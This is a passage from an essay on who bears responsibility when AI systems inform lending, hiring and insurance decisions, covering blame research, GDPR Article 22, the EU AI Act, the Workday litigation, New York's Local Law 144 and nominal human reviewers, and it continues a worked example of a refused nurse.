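John Danaher warned in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that when nobody deserves punishment, people who want someone to punish may look for a scapegoat. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the likely scapegoat as the nearest human operator, who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

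A well-known example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. US safety investigators found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving and reduced the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

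Vasquez was partly to blame, since the investigators also found that she had been looking at her phone. Elish's concept explains why the operator may be blamed, but not how much blame the operator deserves. In the nurse's case, the bank might say that the underwriter failed to check the pay slips. Whether that is fair depends on what he could have noticed in two minutes. If the file listed her as a senior nurse, an income of $52,000 might have looked odd enough to justify spending ten minutes on it. If nothing looked odd, he had no reason to choose her file over the other 239 for a longer check.

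### Answering for a role

Another view is that some people should answer for an outcome because of the position they hold, however little they influenced it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this role responsibility and used a ship's captain as his example. Many navies expect a captain to answer for running aground even if a junior officer was steering while the captain slept. Victims then don't have to work out who did what, and the captain has a reason to train the crew well.

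Applied crudely, this view makes the underwriter answer to the nurse because he signed the refusal, but the manager or the bank itself is a better match for the captain. The underwriter can't change his quota the way a captain can change the watch rota or slow the ship down. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes the transfer of authority, as well as responsibility and accountability, in its definition of good delegation. By that standard, the bank delegated badly when it gave the underwriter responsibility for the decision without the time to make it.

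An organisation can also answer for a role without accepting blame. The bank can explain the refusal, correct the income and compensate the nurse before anyone decides who was at fault. Dismissing or prosecuting an employee who had done nothing wrong would be much harder to justify. But a large bank may treat compensation as a running cost and leave the quota alone, so someone senior also needs a personal reason to change it.

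### How people divide blame between a human and an AI

Experiments partly support Elish. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues gave participants descriptions of crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled jointly. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both did, participants blamed the machine less. In the nurse's case both made mistakes, because the software made a wrong recommendation and the underwriter accepted it.

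People assign some responsibility to AI even when it only advises. In *Intelligence Brings Responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 940 people about drivers helped by a warning system. Participants divided responsibility between the driver and an AI assistant, but not between the driver and a simpler device, even though they regarded both the assistant and the device as tools.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two experiments on bail decisions, with 200 people in each. Participants blamed AI and human agents about equally for the same task, but assigned more of the continuing duties, such as making sure things go well, to humans. They also expected both decision-makers and advisers to justify themselves. These findings are close to the role view, since people seem to separate who caused a harm from who has to deal with it.

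An AI's advice can also change how much blame a person gets for the same conduct. It counted against the radiologists who missed a brain bleed that the AI had found, but it can protect people who follow it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge doctors whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected it and gave standard care got no similar protection. This gives an underwriter one more reason to accept ordinary recommendations, even when they are wrong.

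Managers may also benefit from delegating to machines. In a laboratory experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), people who delegated a task to a machine escaped punishment for the resulting harm more easily than people who delegated it to another person.

Some people are unwilling to make moral judgements about machines. Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2019) described to participants a missile strike on a terrorist compound that would endanger a child. When an AI had to decide on the strike, 72% of participants were comfortable judging it morally, but only 51% were when an autonomous drone had to decide. Participants were also less inclined to see the machines as part of a chain of command than a human pilot, whose place in that chain can help to justify the pilot's actions.

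All these participants read short, complete descriptions, but the nurse would probably never learn about the two-minute limit. To test Elish's idea more directly, researchers could tell only half of the participants about the limit and measure how much blame moves from the underwriter to the manager.

### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone. It might seem that a bank could avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, made that harder. (The CJEU is the EU's Court of Justice.)

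A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it was calculated, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

The CJEU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score to the applicant, because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain the score, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had produced it.

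Such decisions are therefore unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If a lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can ask for a person to intervene and can contest the decision.

This is the clearest case of a court identifying the decision-maker by influence instead of formal authority. But the judgment gives no figure for how much influence is enough. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on the German court's description of how banks used the scores. A bank that refuses 98% of applicants with low scores clearly comes close to that description, but one that refuses 60% may not. After the ruling, SCHUFA said its customers considered the scores important but not usually decisive on their own.

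The nurse's case differs because the bank runs the software itself. European data protection authorities had already stated in 2018 guidelines that a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by using a token reviewer, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The underwriter formally has both, so the nurse would have to argue that his review was a token one because it lasted only two minutes.

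### An explanation the applicant can use

In a later case, an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The ruling, summarised in the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), requires an explanation that lets the customer understand which personal data the company used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result could help. If the company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer can see.

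An explanation could help the nurse more than a second reviewer would. If the bank told her that it had refused her at an income of $52,000 and would have approved her at $75,000, she would see at once that it had her income wrong. This kind of explanation lets the applicant check the data, and she knows her income better than anyone at the bank does.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move away from a general ban with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among EU member states later dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

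### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU AI Act starts from what a system is for. It classes most AI for hiring and for judging people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and does not cover military uses. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement "has no effect on the classification" (quoted in the Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026), so a bank can't take its credit software out of the high-risk class by adding an underwriter.

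Article 6(3) exempts some systems that pose no significant risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists four kinds: those that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. Vendors may be tempted to claim the last exemption, because they can describe almost any ranking as preparation for a human choice.

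But a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation or performance at work. Software that scores job applicants therefore could not use the exemption, though software that only converts their résumés into a common format probably could. Cuatrecasas adds that the exemptions do not apply to part of a larger system if the parts' combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. This should stop a vendor from splitting one ranking tool into several supposedly minor ones.

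Vendors assess for themselves whether they qualify, as the law firm Freshfields explains. They must document the assessment and enter the system in a public database, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026). This makes it easier for anyone who checks to find a false claim.

The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could reasonably argue that support includes time. But the high-risk duties for hiring and credit have been delayed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so the nurse could not rely on them yet.

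### Vendors and employers in US law

US law has no general equivalent of Article 22. In employment, the main question is who is liable for discrimination. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court is considering whether a software vendor can be liable.

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and says every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him proceed with claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it. She contrasted Workday's alleged role with that of a company that makes spreadsheet software, whose customer sorts workers by birth date and removes everyone over 40. That company would not be the employer's agent, because it takes no part in choosing the rule.

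Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, turns the recommendation view into a legal test by proposing that a vendor's responsibility depend on its "decisional weight". A vendor that supplies a database has none, while one whose software rejects people before a recruiter sees them has a great deal. If the software only makes recommendations, the vendor's weight depends on whether recruiters really consider them or almost never override them.

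Under this test, the same software could make a vendor the agent of an employer whose recruiters accept all the software's output, but not of one whose recruiters read each file. The vendor may not know which employer is which. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday makes a related argument that a court would have to examine its role job by job. Chang would count a vendor's own advertising, such as a promise to cut recruiters' screening time by a stated percentage, as evidence.

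Employers have less room to argue that a later stage of a decision corrected a problem in an earlier one. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with 80% of White candidates. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the White ones. The Supreme Court held that this final result was no defence against claims by the people the test had excluded. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), it held that an employer could be liable when biased supervisors influenced a dismissal, even though someone else made the final decision. Both cases predate modern hiring software, but they support examining early stages separately.

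Nobody has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated or whether Workday actually acted as an agent. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. FMG Law reports that in June 2026 the court also let disability claims proceed on the theory that the software may use signs of disability such as employment gaps. In July the court refused Workday an early appeal, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

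Workday now wants to break up the group bringing the age claims. It argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the members, and that the plaintiffs' data does not include applicants' ages. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. If Workday is right about the evidence, part of the applicants' difficulty is that they cannot see what happened to their own applications.

The federal government has withdrawn its guidance on AI in hiring and told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Chang notes that the statute has not changed, so private lawsuits can continue. Some states have gone further. California's rules of October 2025 treat anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, including through automated systems, as its agent. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), Connecticut has barred employers since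 October 2026 from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

### New York City's test

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring tools independently audited for bias each year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this standard if the employer relies only on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including those reached by people.

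This test measures influence, but employers apply it to their own tools. Suppose an employer interviews only applicants who get high scores from its software, then weights the score at 30% and experience and the interview at 35% each. The score alone decides the outcome for everyone who isn't interviewed. An employer that looks only at its formula for the finalists would miss this, and the tool would seem to fall outside the law because the score isn't the most heavily weighted factor.

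In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices from 13. The others may have been breaking the law, using no such tools, or relying on the law's definition of a covered tool, and an outsider could not tell which. Penalties reach $1,500 per violation, but they matter only if the city looks for violations. The city had found one among 32 companies, while a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

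### Reasons for refusing a loan

US lenders have to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal. The applicant is entitled to the specific main reasons, and the lender cannot just say that the score was too low.

The official commentary on Regulation B covers lenders that use both a score and human judgement. If the applicant failed at the scoring stage, the reasons the lender gives for refusing the loan must come from the score. If the applicant passed that stage but an underwriter then refused the loan, the reasons must come from the underwriter's assessment. The lender therefore has to work out which stage stopped the application.

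It would help the nurse less than the Austrian ruling might. The notice can give a standard reason, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", without showing the income the bank used. If the bank had recorded her income wrongly, she might conclude that she earned too little.

### What the rules catch at each stage

| Rule | Search | Ranking | Recommendation | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
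| GDPR, Article 22 | Rarely, since missing an advert seldom counts as a significant decision | Yes, if the score largely determines the outcome | Yes, if the review is only a token | Yes, if refusal is automatic |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Targeted job adverts, but not loan adverts | Yes | Yes | Automatic rejection, but not routine payments |
| US employment discrimination law | Yes in principle, but people seldom know they were missed | Yes | Yes, though vendors' liability is unsettled | Yes, mainly against the employer |
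| New York City's Local Law 144 | No, if the person has not applied | Only if the output has enough weight | Only if the output has enough weight | Yes, if the tool alone rejects people |
| US duty to explain credit refusals | No, if the person has not applied | Reasons must come from the score if it caused the refusal | Reasons must be the ones the lender actually used | Refusal triggers the duty |

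The search column is the weakest because most of these rights begin only when someone applies or is refused. None of these laws helps in targeting, where weapons rules focus on execution. None directly covers the manager who set the two-minute limit, although the AI Act's duty to support reviewers comes closest.

### Adding a reviewer on paper

A firm that wants to avoid these rules can put a person between the software and the outcome and give that person almost nothing to do. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* cites a system at Cigna, a US health insurer, that reportedly let company doctors deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica, which revealed the practice in 2023, reported more than 300,000 denials in two months, which at that speed is about 100 hours of doctors' time. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account.

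How well this tactic works depends on the rule. It fails under the AI Act because human involvement doesn't change the classification. Under Article 22, it should fail if a regulator learns how little the reviewer does, but the regulator would need records of review times, overrides and, ideally, responses to planted errors. In New York, an employer can simply say that its recruiters give other factors more weight. Under the US credit rules, an underwriter could adopt the software's conclusion as their own, and the notice would then give a plausible reason without revealing that it came from the software.

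A nominal reviewer may also help a vendor in court. Each recruiter's click on "reject" supports the vendor's claim that it decided nothing, unless the applicants can show that the recruiters accepted nearly all of its recommendations. The employer and the vendor usually hold the evidence for that.

*AI and the Accountability Lag* suggests asking what would happen to an organisation's oversight if its use of AI grew a hundredfold. Producing another hundred recommendations takes almost no extra work, but somebody still has to look at each disputed one. The bank could never review every file thoroughly, since ten minutes on each of the day's 240 would take 40 hours.

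The bank would have time to reopen the files that applicants challenge. If it told rejected applicants which figures it had used, and five of them a day reported a mistake, checking those five files would take 50 minutes. The nurse would probably be among the people reporting mistakes. But someone the bank's software never selected for an offer would have no refusal to challenge.
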